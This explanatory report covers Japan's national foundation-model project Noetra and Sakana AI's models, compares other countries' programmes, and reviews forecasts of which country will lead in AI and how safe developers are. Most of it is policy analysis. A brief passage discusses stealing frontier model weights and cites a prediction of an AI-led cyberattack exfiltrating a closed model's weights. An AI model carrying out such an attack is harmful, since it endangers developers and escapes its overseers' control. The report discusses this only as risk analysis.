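On 30 June 2026, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) chose a new company, Noetra, to build a Japanese foundation model, a large general model that other companies can adapt. Noetra's core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, and it will work with AIST, a national research institute (News On Japan, *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*). The government has promised up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years. It will provide 387.3 billion yen of that in fiscal 2026, and the rest depends on progress (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*).

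44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra. Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* lists participants including the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, the chip-equipment maker Tokyo Electron, steel companies, banks, and several of Japan's other AI developers. Most of the engineers are on loan from these organisations. Noetra plans to build a reasoning model with strong Japanese in stages, starting this fiscal year. By fiscal 2028 it plans to have a model that handles text, images, video and audio, and by fiscal 2030 one that understands physical space.

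The final stage is for "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer* reports a target of roughly one trillion parameters by the end of the decade. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro already has three trillion. A smaller model may make sense because robots need fast responses, but it is an odd choice for a project intended to overtake all competitors.

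Japan could meet its official goals without overtaking anyone in general-purpose models. The government wants more than 30% of the world market for AI robotics by 2040, according to NVIDIA (2026). It also wants 10 million AI-equipped robots working in more than a dozen sectors by then, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026).

### How far the money and chips would go

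Spread evenly over five years, 1 trillion yen is about $1.2 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026:

1.24 ÷ 725 ≈ 0.17%

At that rate, the four American companies spend Japan's five-year total in about three days. Much of the American spending goes on data centres that serve customers, and Noetra has private money too, so Chinese start-ups are a better comparison. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July alone, and DeepSeek has raised about $22 billion since June. Noetra's public funding is therefore within the range of companies that trail the frontier by months, though near the bottom.

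By the end of 2025, SoftBank Group had invested more than $30 billion in OpenAI, about five times what the Japanese government has promised for the national model.

Noetra plans to build a 140-megawatt data centre with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Tom's Hardware puts the hardware cost at $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion, which would be roughly a third or more of the public money. Construction should begin in April 2027 and operation in June 2028.

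One Rubin does eight-bit arithmetic about as fast as nine H100s, so the whole site would have the equivalent of about 240,000 H100s, a fifth of what Colossus 2 has today. Even so, Noetra's site could in principle match the computing used to train DeepSeek's V4-Pro, equivalent to about 8.4 million hours on H100-class chips, in a day and a half.

The date is the problem because the frontier is still advancing. If it keeps rising by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, it will gain about 30 points between April 2026 and June 2028, more than the gap between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

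Until then, Noetra will use machines run by Japanese providers. SoftBank finished a system with over 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in July 2025, according to SB Intuitions' *SoftBank Corp. to Build the World's Largest AI Computing Infrastructure* (2025). AIST runs a public supercomputer, ABCI 3.0, with about 6,100 Nvidia H200 chips, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. ABCI 3.0 could run V4-Pro's training in about eight weeks if nobody else used it.

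Japan therefore already has enough chips for one such training run. But a developer also needs chips for the many experiments that come before it, and researchers who know which experiments to try. By The Economist's count, Japan has so few top researchers that Noetra may find it harder to hire them than to get chips.

### Sakana AI

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, is Japan's best-known AI company abroad. David Ha, a former Google researcher, founded it in 2023 with Llion Jones and Ren Ito. He deliberately stayed out of the race to build large models, and Sakana built on other companies' models instead. Ha told AFP in September 2025 that for a new company entering that race, "the chance of success is actually quite low, especially in Japan" (interview carried by SpaceDaily).

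**Fugu** is a language model that manages other language models. It answers easy requests itself. For hard ones, it picks several models from a pool, gives each part of the work, checks the results and combines them into one answer. The customer sees a single model. By Sakana's own figures, Fugu's stronger version matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks in June 2026.

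*Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that early users were less impressed. The AI researcher Ethan Mollick found that Fugu took 30 minutes on his usual coding tests and produced worse results than Fable. Another user had Fugu and Claude Opus 4.8 write the same simple game. Fugu took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, while Opus took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, but he preferred Opus's version.

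Sakana included Claude Opus among the models Fugu coordinated in its benchmarks. Fugu's scores therefore measure how well a Japanese company can coordinate foreign models, and provide little evidence of how good a model it could train.

Namazu is a family of foreign open-weight models that Sakana has trained further for Japanese users. The first versions, from March 2026, were based on DeepSeek's V3.1, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to ASCII.jp's *Sakana AI、「Sakana Chat」公開 日本向けに調整したオープンウェイトモデルを採用*. Sakana AI acknowledges that the version it later offered through an API is based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The newest, Namazu Small, is based on an Nvidia model, according to Sutter's *Sakana AI Releases Namazu Small, a 30B Model*.

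Sawara, which Sakana announced at a symposium on 26 October 2026, will be the first language model the company trains from scratch. Realtid's *Japans drag mot USA och Kina* reports Ha as saying that development begins in November, and HeadTopics' *Sakana AIが独自大規模言語モデル開発へ「Sawara」事前学習開始* reports that pre-training starts in December. Both can be right, since development includes preparing the data and software, which comes before pre-training. In its account of the symposium, Sakana AI (2026) says it will release the first model, a small one, in spring 2027 if all goes well.

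A larger Sawara, with several hundred billion parameters or more, should follow later in 2027. Even that model would be smaller than DeepSeek's V4-Pro of April 2026.

Ha changed course because he thinks training from scratch has become affordable, now that open models have improved and knowledge about data and training methods is easier to get. Durva More reports in *Nvidia-backed Sakana AI CEO warns foundation models losing value* that Ha also calls foundation models one of the fastest-depreciating assets in history. If he is right on both points, Sawara will be cheap to build but will lose its value quickly, because everyone else can make the same savings.

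Sakana argues that because most compute goes on experiments, progress in language models depends on research efficiency multiplied by compute, not just on access to chips. The formula is reasonable, but it doesn't favour Sakana. A company with a hundredth of a rival's compute would need to be a hundred times as efficient at research to keep up, and Sakana has raised only about $200 million in each of two large funding rounds.

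Sakana hopes that AI can do much of the research. In October, Sakana AI (2026) reported that it had run a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model as a team of agents, had the model judge which way of organising the team worked best, and then trained the model on that team's work. After two rounds, the model's score per token of output was 1.2 to 1.6 times the original's on four research benchmarks. This is a useful efficiency gain, but larger developers can use the method too, because Sakana published it along with the code.

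### Which Japanese models are Japanese?

Several other Japanese companies do train models from scratch. SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI subsidiary, built one with about 460 billion parameters in fiscal 2024, and SoftBank (2025) planned to sell a 70-billion-parameter model called Sarashina mini. The telephone company NTT trained tsuzumi 2, a 30-billion-parameter model from October 2025 that can run on a single chip. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo start-up, trains the PLaMo models, including one with 100 billion parameters in 2024.

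In March 2026 the online shopping company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0. It has about 700 billion parameters, which would make it the largest of these models, but its configuration files list DeepSeek's V3 architecture.

Rakuten is not unusual, since four of ten government-supported companies that were building on an existing model chose a Chinese one. The Decoder reports that large Japanese companies also increasingly rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba in their daily work. Starting from a foreign model makes sense for a small company, because it benefits from an enormous pre-training run without paying for it. But a strong score for a "Japanese" model may then mostly reflect somebody else's training.

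There are few direct comparisons between Japanese and foreign models, and the clearest one covers only very small models. On a set of Japanese tasks run by the research project Swallow LLM, SB Intuitions' Sarashina2.2, with about three billion parameters, scored 0.516 and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B scored 0.511. Scores this close suggest that a Japanese company can match a Chinese one on Japanese text when both models are small.

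Other results are harder to interpret. A version of Namazu answered 96.4% of the questions in Japan's 2026 medical licensing exam correctly. Sakana AI's partner Aillis calls this the best published score among domestic models designated by a METI programme, although Namazu is built on foreign models. Sakana says that Namazu Small beats a much larger Nvidia model on the average of 25 benchmarks, but a company's choice of benchmarks can make its model look better than it is, as DeepSeek's did. None of these results shows that a model trained from scratch in Japan is near the American frontier.

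### The case for a model that isn't the best

In 2026 Japan saw why a country might want its own model, when the United States placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models and customers abroad lost access. According to News On Japan, Anthropic said on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on Claude Fable 5 and that the company would start offering the model again the next day. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* cites the episode as proof that access can disappear overnight. A factory that depends on a foreign model needs a working substitute, but it doesn't need the best model in the world.

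Fugu can switch to another model if one supplier drops out, but it can't help much if several American suppliers drop out at once.

Japan could instead download a foreign open-weight model. Nobody could withdraw the copy, and factory data would stay in the country. Sakana has shown that further training can change how such a model answers political questions. One of Namazu's base models refused 72% of questions on subjects such as Japanese history and diplomacy, but almost none after Sakana's training.

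Downloading a model doesn't guarantee access to the next version. China's proposed export controls could make its best future models harder to get, and Alibaba has already stopped publishing the weights of its top line. People who download a model also learn little about what went into it. According to Realtid, Ha says public bodies often want to know about the training data, adapt the model and run it without an outside cloud service.

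These demands are strictest in defence. Japan's Defence Ministry plans to use Japanese-developed AI in its command and control systems, and in late November Sakana set up a subsidiary to compete for the work, according to Jiji Press. A ministry might reasonably choose a weaker model it can inspect over a stronger one a foreign government could cut off.

Japan has a fairly good case for sovereign AI even without claiming that it will lead. The case is weakest on hardware, because Noetra's data centre will run on American-designed chips and networking, and the US government could still block replacements or upgrades. Japan would keep whatever it had already installed, so it would have some protection but would still depend on the United States.

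### Where Japan is already strong

Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print circuits, and Tokyo Electron is one of the largest makers of chip equipment. These strengths give Japan influence over who can make advanced chips. In July 2023, for example, it restricted exports of 23 kinds of chip-making equipment, which made it harder for China to expand production. But supplying chipmakers doesn't by itself help Japan build better language models, and it still has to buy its AI chips from abroad.

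Robotics is more promising. Language models learn from text that anyone can collect from the internet, but there is no comparable public store of factory robot data. Noetra's members own a great many robots and the data those robots produce. If the members share that data, Noetra could have training material that OpenAI and Moonshot would struggle to buy. They may well not share it, because some of them are direct competitors.

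The advantage might also matter less than Japan hopes. Sakana and the University of Tokyo used general models that can interpret images to plan a robot's movements from a few demonstrations, without retraining the models. One model proposed a plan, a simulator ran it, and another model reviewed the result. On six simulated tasks, the system found a successful plan 25% of the time with one attempt and 73% of the time with 45. If general models can learn to control robots this way, the country with the best general models could do well in robotics too.

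### France, South Korea and the Emirates

The table compares Japan with three other countries that have serious programmes. The models and computing projects listed for the other three date from mid-2025 to early 2026, so their developers may have newer ones by now.

| Country | Model trained from scratch | Parameters | Large computing project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | SB Intuitions' large model (fiscal 2024) | about 460 billion | 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, due June 2028 |
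| France | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | 675 billion | 18,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in a first phase |
| South Korea | SK Telecom's A.X K1 (around the end of 2025) | 519 billion | more than 260,000 Nvidia chips, for the government and four companies |
| United Arab Emirates | K2 Think V2 (January 2026) | 70 billion | a one-gigawatt site, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026 |

**Mistral**, a Paris company, is probably the strongest developer in the four countries. It trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips and published the weights. At launch, Mistral said the model ranked sixth among open-weight models on LMArena, a public ranking based on which answers users prefer. DeepSeek-V3.2, released the day before, was seven and a half months behind the American frontier. Mistral's model was therefore probably further behind, though user preferences are a rough measure of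 capability.

**South Korea** runs its national AI programme as a contest. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, gave them access to chips and planned to eliminate the weaker ones in rounds. In January 2026 it dropped two, including the internet company Naver, which had used an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's looser approach would have allowed that component. LG, which advanced, said its 236-billion-parameter K-EXAONE ranked seventh among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index.

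South Korea's programme aims to reach 95% of the performance of leading models released in the previous six months. A team could meet that target and still be about a year behind the frontier if the model it was compared with was already several months old, since DeepSeek-V3.2's 6% gap on Epoch AI's index amounted to a lag of eight months.

**The United Arab Emirates** has the most ambitious computing plans for its size, but much of that capacity won't serve Emirati developers. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. The country's own models are smaller than frontier systems. The first K2 Think, from a university in Abu Dhabi, started from an Alibaba model. The second has 70 billion parameters and uses a base that the university trained itself. It is impressive work for a university but still far from the frontier.

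### What would it take for one of them to lead?

Pooling resources is the simplest idea. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.3 H100s, the Japanese, French and South Korean projects in the table add up to about 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly three-quarters of Colossus 2's computing power, and the three countries wouldn't finish installing it until 2028 or later. Most of South Korea's chips also belong to companies such as Samsung and Hyundai, which want them for their own factories. A pooled project could compete seriously with the Chinese developers, but it would need several times as much computing power to lead.

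A joint project would also be awkward politically. Each country wants its own model to avoid depending on foreigners, but in a joint project most partners would depend on a data centre in another country. They would have to agree on who holds the weights, who can switch the system off and whose companies get to use it first. Noetra shows that competitors within one country can agree on such things when the government pays, but nobody has shown that several governments can.

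The partners would have an unusual advantage in bargaining for chips. South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, Japan supplies chip materials, and the Netherlands has ASML, which is also Mistral's largest shareholder. Together, they could demand a bigger share of the finished chips in return for what they supply. So far, they have mostly used that position to support American controls on China.

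A cheaper route would be a new training method that needs far less compute, which is roughly what Sakana is looking for. But the advantage would last only until American companies copied the method, as with DeepSeek's efficiency methods. A small country could also gain quickly if a leading American developer, or many of its researchers, moved there. Sakana has recruited some well-known foreigners, including the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber as an adviser, but this is still far short of a frontier team.

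In Japan, Noetra should finish the first stage of its reasoning model by March 2027, and Sawara Small is due that spring. If either matches Chinese models of the same size on independent tests, Japan will at least have shown that it can train competitive models from scratch. That would make its plans for larger models later in the decade much more believable.

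## What do past and present forecasts say about who will lead?

People have been predicting since the early 1980s that the United States would lose its lead in AI, first to Japan and later to China. That hasn't happened yet, but experts who expected China to stay years behind were also wrong. Most current numerical forecasts favour the United States for the next few years.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

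In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched a ten-year programme called Fifth Generation Computer Systems. MITI had helped Japanese companies catch up in steel, cars and memory chips. Now it wanted them to invent a computer that could reason from stored knowledge.

The project used logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer answers questions by searching for proofs. Given that Aiko is Ken's parent, Ken is Yui's parent, and a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can prove that Aiko is Yui's grandparent. Each step in a proof is a logical inference. Workstations of the time performed about 100,000 inferences a second, and the project aimed for between 100 million and a billion by having many processors work on a proof at once.

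Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans about the project in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. They thought the United States was two to three years ahead but was squandering that lead "at the rate of one day per day", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race*. Taken literally, that meant Japan would catch up by 1986. Lehmann-Haupt (1983), reviewing the book for The New York Times, wrote that it pointed "with a trembling finger" at Japan's plans.

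The project did build five parallel computers, a programming language for them, and programs for legal reasoning and proving theorems. Hardly anyone wanted to buy the machines, because ordinary processors improved so quickly that off-the-shelf workstations soon outperformed them.

The software had a deeper problem. When several rules might apply, the project's programming language picked one and permanently discarded the others. This made it easier to divide work among processors, but the computer could miss a proof that followed from its own facts and rules. People also had to write those rules by hand, whereas later advances in AI came mostly from systems that learn from data.

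The New York Times concluded in June 1992 that one benefit of the project was that it had trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers, according to an extract published by Watkins. The article also described Japan's high-definition television system, which was reaching the market after two decades of work just as the industry seemed about to switch from analogue to digital.

Japan spent about $320 million on the Fifth Generation project. The US Defense Department responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. American companies set up a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Britain, which Japan had invited to join its project, started the Alvey Programme instead. The Fifth Generation machines failed for their own technical and commercial reasons, so this rival spending doesn't explain why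 Japan failed to take the lead.

Qian thinks many claims about China's AI advantages mistake ambitions for achievements. Feigenbaum and McCorduck made the same mistake about Japan. But the comparison is limited because Japan had only a plan in 1983, while Chinese developers already have models within months of the frontier.

### Forecasts about China since 2017

In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan for the country to keep pace with the world's most advanced AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In language models, China missed the first target, since it had nothing comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. It arguably met the second with DeepSeek's models. The third is vague enough that Beijing could claim success by citing papers and patents, even if the best models were still American.

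In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who invests in Chinese start-ups, argued that the main discoveries in AI had been made and that success now depended on putting them to use. He thought this would favour China, which had abundant data, determined entrepreneurs, many competent engineers and a supportive government. He expected China to lead within five years in consumer internet services and in perception, which includes face recognition, while the United States stayed ahead in business software.

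Lee was right that Chinese companies would be strong competitors, but discovery was far from over. Large language models needed new research and huge amounts of compute, both of which favoured American companies. Lee had acknowledged that another breakthrough as important as deep learning could upset his forecast.

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned in 2021 that China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change. That decade has five years left, and trends have since changed. The US government restricted chip exports in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. A warning that leads governments to act is hard to score, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

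Chow reports that by late 2022, some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead. They overestimated the lead, since DeepSeek nearly matched GPT-4 within 14 months of GPT-4's release.

DeepSeek's R1 model then led many people to the opposite conclusion. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* says that R1 matched or surpassed the best American models, and repeats the misleading claim that R1 cost less than $6 million.

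The State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* gives R1's score on a mathematics competition as 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. The competition has 30 problems, so the difference is less than a fifth of one problem. Matching a strong American model on some tests was a considerable achievement, but R1 didn't take a lasting lead. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, R1 briefly drew level with the best American system on Stanford's measure in February 2025.

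In July 2026, Chow wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks" after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. But on Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still more than four months behind.

### Current forecasts

Recent forecasts use very different definitions of leading. The market price in the table comes from Orrery's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?*, a page that tracks the betting site Polymarket. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates what Lin and Yao said at a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Dagens PS's *AI-vd:n*, a Swedish article, reports what Delangue told CNBC.

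| Forecaster | Date | What would have to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders on Polymarket | Mid-May 2026 | A Chinese company has the top model on the Arena ranking of user preferences by 31 December 2026 | 8% |
| Lin Junyang, Alibaba's Qwen team | January 2026 | The leading AI company is Chinese in three to five years | 20% at most |
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | January 2026 | The same | "Quite high" |
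| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Mid-2026 | Chinese developers start to dominate the frontier in 2026 or 2027 | Would not surprise him |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | November 2025 | China wins the AI race (no definition) | Will happen |

A share in this market pays $1 if the answer is yes, so a price of eight cents implies a probability of about 8%. But the market had only about $11,200 available for trading and no trades in the previous day. Prices for unlikely outcomes are also slow to correct. If the true chance were 5%, betting against China at 92 cents would earn an expected profit of about 3% by the end of the year, little more than a savings account might pay. The price also predates Kimi K3.

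Some reports of the Beijing panel give Lin's 20% as a ceiling. Liu, in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes him as saying "Below 20 percent", and The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* also reports less than 20%. ChinaTalk and Liu both report that he called 20% already very optimistic. Lin said that American companies have 10 to 100 times as much compute and put much of it into research on the next generation of models. Serving customers used up most of Alibaba's compute.

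Yao, who used to work at OpenAI, based his forecast on China's record in manufacturing and electric vehicles, where its companies copied foreign products quickly and often improved on them. People made a similar argument about Japan in 1983. His optimism depended on China solving its lithography problem, building a stronger market for business software, and finding more people willing to work on ideas that might fail. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, gave no probability but warned that the gap might be widening, because American companies keep most of their models closed and open releases can make China look closer than it is.

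Huang told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, and mentioned its cheap energy and lighter regulation. Within hours he softened this, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind" and that it was vital for America to win. The Swedish headline overstated Delangue's remark as a claim that China is winning the race, when he had only said that he wouldn't be surprised if China came to dominate the frontier.

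The best-known expert surveys also leave open which country will lead, because their questions are mostly about when AI will reach certain capabilities and how dangerous it will be.

### A forecast that came true on paper

The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes predictions every October and grades them a year later. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) predicted that a Chinese lab would top a global leaderboard. Before the grading, *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* set a demanding standard for this prediction. The model had to lead in broad capability, not just on a narrow task, and stay ahead after routine updates.

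The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts the prediction as a hit because Kimi K3 came first in Arena's ranking for web development in July. It acknowledges that Kimi K3 led on one task, not overall. The prediction failed by the earlier standard.

Since 2018 the annual report has graded 33 of its 69 predictions (48%) as hits. One miss was its 2018 prediction that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between China and the United States within a year. This happened in 2020, after the deadline, when Washington cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Forecasts about AI often predict an event correctly but get its timing wrong.

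*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes the frontier as a race between three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. None of the report's nine new predictions names a leading country.

### Who benefits from each answer?

Many of these forecasts come from sources with a financial or policy interest in AI. Nvidia wants permission to sell more chips to China, and a forecast that China is about to win would support Huang's argument that export controls are failing. Hugging Face distributes open models, many of them Chinese. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter controls on them. Benaich invests in AI companies and grades his own predictions. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published Chow's article about a lead of weeks.

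Lin's estimate deserves some extra weight because he was talking down his own employer's chances in front of a Chinese audience. But Chinese companies can also benefit from pessimism, since it supports requests for more money and chips. The panel's moderator ended by calling for both.

### What could change the leader?

**A long American pause** would be the most direct way for China to catch up. A lag of six and a half months is about 7.6 points on Epoch AI's index at the usual pace of 14 points a year. If American progress halved and Chinese progress continued at that pace, China would catch up in about 13 months. It might take longer, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from.

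The first sign would be several Chinese records in a row. But if American companies paused only their releases, a Chinese model could top the public rankings while those companies used better models internally.

**More chips** would take longer to have an effect. If Washington relaxed its controls, Nvidia would report large licensed sales before anyone used the chips to produce a better model. If China learned to make advanced chips itself, working lithography machines and then factory output should be visible years in advance. Lin recalled that Alibaba's chip team asked him in 2021 what models would look like three years later, because a new chip took that long to develop and release.

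**A new method that needs much less compute** could appear with little warning. Lin thinks scarcity of compute might lead Chinese developers to one, perhaps by designing a model and its chip together, though he didn't think this very likely. Yao's comments suggest otherwise, since he thinks Chinese researchers prefer problems already shown to be solvable. An early sign would be a company scoring much higher on tests with unpublished questions when its compute had barely grown. If that company also stopped publishing its methods, it might keep the advantage for a while.

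**Stealing a leading model's weights** would give the thief that model's capabilities immediately, but not the next model or the chips to train it. A Chinese developer that stole the best American model would catch up briefly, then fall behind again unless it could improve the model as fast as the American developer did. Signs of a theft might include the victim disclosing a break-in, or a Chinese model suddenly improving and sharing unusual behaviors with an American one. A government that used the stolen model secretly might leave no public sign. One of the State of AI Report's new predictions is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading lab's closed model within a year, though it doesn't say who would be behind it.

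If progress at the frontier stalled, China could catch up without doing anything new. The first sign would be American models that used much more compute but barely improved. This is easy to mistake for models nearing the maximum score on a benchmark, which Benaich notes now happens within months. The evidence would therefore have to come from tests that were still hard for the best models.

If better models stopped appearing every few months, countries would tie in capability and compete on cost and everyday use. Li Cheng of the University of Hong Kong thinks China's strengths in energy and industrial applications could erode the American lead (Chow, 2026, *US AI lead vulnerable to China amid ‘structural challenges’*). SAN reports that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, ten times as much as the United States. This advantage would matter more if AI progress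 stalled.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI could also make a change of leader less likely. The company with the best model can use it to write code, run experiments and suggest improvements to the next model. If the next one is better at research, the company improves even faster, and rivals with weaker models fall further behind.

A lot depends on how much of the work AI can take over. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast as people do, and people do the rest at the old speed, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

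1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Benaich cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's measured AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If that meant 26% of the working time, and Claude did its part instantly, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it could be up to ten times as fast. Automating the last few tasks can therefore speed up research more than automating the first quarter.

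Whether faster American research would lengthen China's lag depends on whether Chinese developers get the same speedup. If American progress became 30% faster, rising from 14 points a year to 18.2, while Chinese progress stayed at 14, a lag of six and a half months would grow to about ten and a half months in two years. If Chinese developers got the same speedup as soon as their models reached the level at which American developers had got it, the lag would stay at six and a half months, although the gap in points would grow by 30%.

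Chinese companies might not get the same boost, because AI systems that do research need chips for their experiments, just as human researchers do. But some of the methods are easy to copy. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a program called autoresearch, which anyone in China can use. In it, an AI agent edits training code, runs five-minute experiments on a single chip and keeps the changes that work. It could run nearly 100 experiments in eight hours.

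How much AI speeds up research today is still disputed. Anthropic's figure comes from its own index, with ratings made by its own models. Human researchers set the tasks and supervised the work, so a task that Claude "led" was not fully automated. Anthropic reports that AI is speeding up its development, but Benaich notes that nobody has demonstrated sustained improvement without people.

A better test would give an AI team and a human-led team equal time and compute, then compare their results. The State of AI Report predicts that an AI team that sets its own agenda will win such a comparison by October 2027. If this happened first at an American company, the case for a growing American lead would be much stronger.

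### Likely leaders in two and ten years

The probabilities below are judgements, not results from a forecasting model. The leader here is the country whose developers have the highest-scoring public model on a broad index such as Epoch AI's. Google DeepMind counts as American.

| Leader | Late 2028 | Late 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 91% | 60% |
| China | 8% | 32% |
| Another country or a joint project | 1% | 8% |

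Two years is too short for China to solve its chip shortage, and the new limits on renting chips abroad will probably make the shortage worse at first. China's best chances of leading by 2028 are a long American pause, a large relaxation of the controls, or a well-timed release that puts a Chinese model in the lead for a few weeks. Japan's chance is well under 1%, since its national project will only just have opened its main data centre by then.

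Within ten years, China could have enough chips of its own, and it already has the researchers and electricity to use them well. The United States is still the favourite because its companies have more compute and money and may benefit first from automated research. After these two, a joint project among American allies seems more likely to lead than any other single country. Japan might have a 2% chance of leading alone, mostly through a new method or a shift in AI towards robotics.

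The ten-year figures are much less certain than the two-year ones, and evidence from the next year could change them considerably. If the Chinese lag fell below three months by the end of 2027 despite the rental limits, China's chance of leading in 2036 would be closer to one half. If the lag grew to more than a year, that chance would be closer to one in five.

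## Are AI systems built in one country safer than those built in another?

The leading American companies publish much more about how they test their models than Chinese companies do. But some American companies score worse on safety than some Chinese ones, and the most serious known incidents of 2026 involved American systems. Much of the apparent difference between countries comes from how capable a model is, whether anyone can download it, and which company built it.

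### Grading the developers

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best and decided which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores. An A is worth 4 points, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0.

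| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 | F | C− |
| Alibaba | China | D− | 0.87 | F | C− |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | D− | F |
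| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F |

If Google DeepMind counts as American, the five American companies average 1.78 points and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of about one point. But the American scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread of two points, so a company's name is a better guide to its grade than its country is. The French company Mistral came last, even though the European Union is a leader in regulating AI safety.

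Some headlines give a different ranking because they refer to an older edition. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, for example, describes the results from December 2025. xAI got a D then and has since fallen below Z.ai and Alibaba.

Even the best grades are poor. In existential safety, which covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities, no company got more than a D+, and Meta, xAI, Mistral and all three Chinese companies failed. The reviewers also criticised the leading American companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause.

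Critics often object that the index rewards Western forms of disclosure. Companies get credit for signing the EU's code of practice on AI, for reporting to a scheme run by the G7, which China does not belong to, and for answering the Future of Life Institute's own survey, which only one Chinese company, Z.ai, answered. A company that reports its tests privately to a Chinese regulator gets little credit. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. To reduce the bias, it gave reviewers an explanation of Chinese rules. In the previous edition, reviewers praised China's binding requirements on labelling AI content and reporting incidents.

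The "current harms" domain is a partial check on this objection, because it relies less on company documents. It covers how models perform on safety benchmarks and how well their safeguards withstand attacks, along with privacy, military use and the handling of past incidents. Alibaba is 1.4 points behind OpenAI overall, but only one grade step behind it here (C− compared with C), and well ahead of Meta. Most of Alibaba's deficit therefore comes from weak evidence about its testing, planning and governance rather than from its models' benchmark results. This weak evidence is still a safety problem, because benchmarks mostly measure today's harms and companies need good testing and governance to catch new dangers as models improve.

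### How often Chinese companies publish safety tests

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis published a count of safety disclosures by nine Chinese developers, summarised in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Of 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, nine of them by the day of release. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813. It accepted results on harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities and similar subjects, but not general statements that a company had tested a model.

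The 3.6% figure may make Chinese developers look worse than a count of their main models would. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the total includes 116 research models, and that a result for one size of a model did not count for its other sizes. If a company tested its main model thoroughly and released it in ten sizes, it would score only 10%. SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the percentages to rank companies, because companies name and count versions differently.

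SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports with some of their major models, but American companies also release many small models, so the percentage of all their releases with safety reports might be low too.

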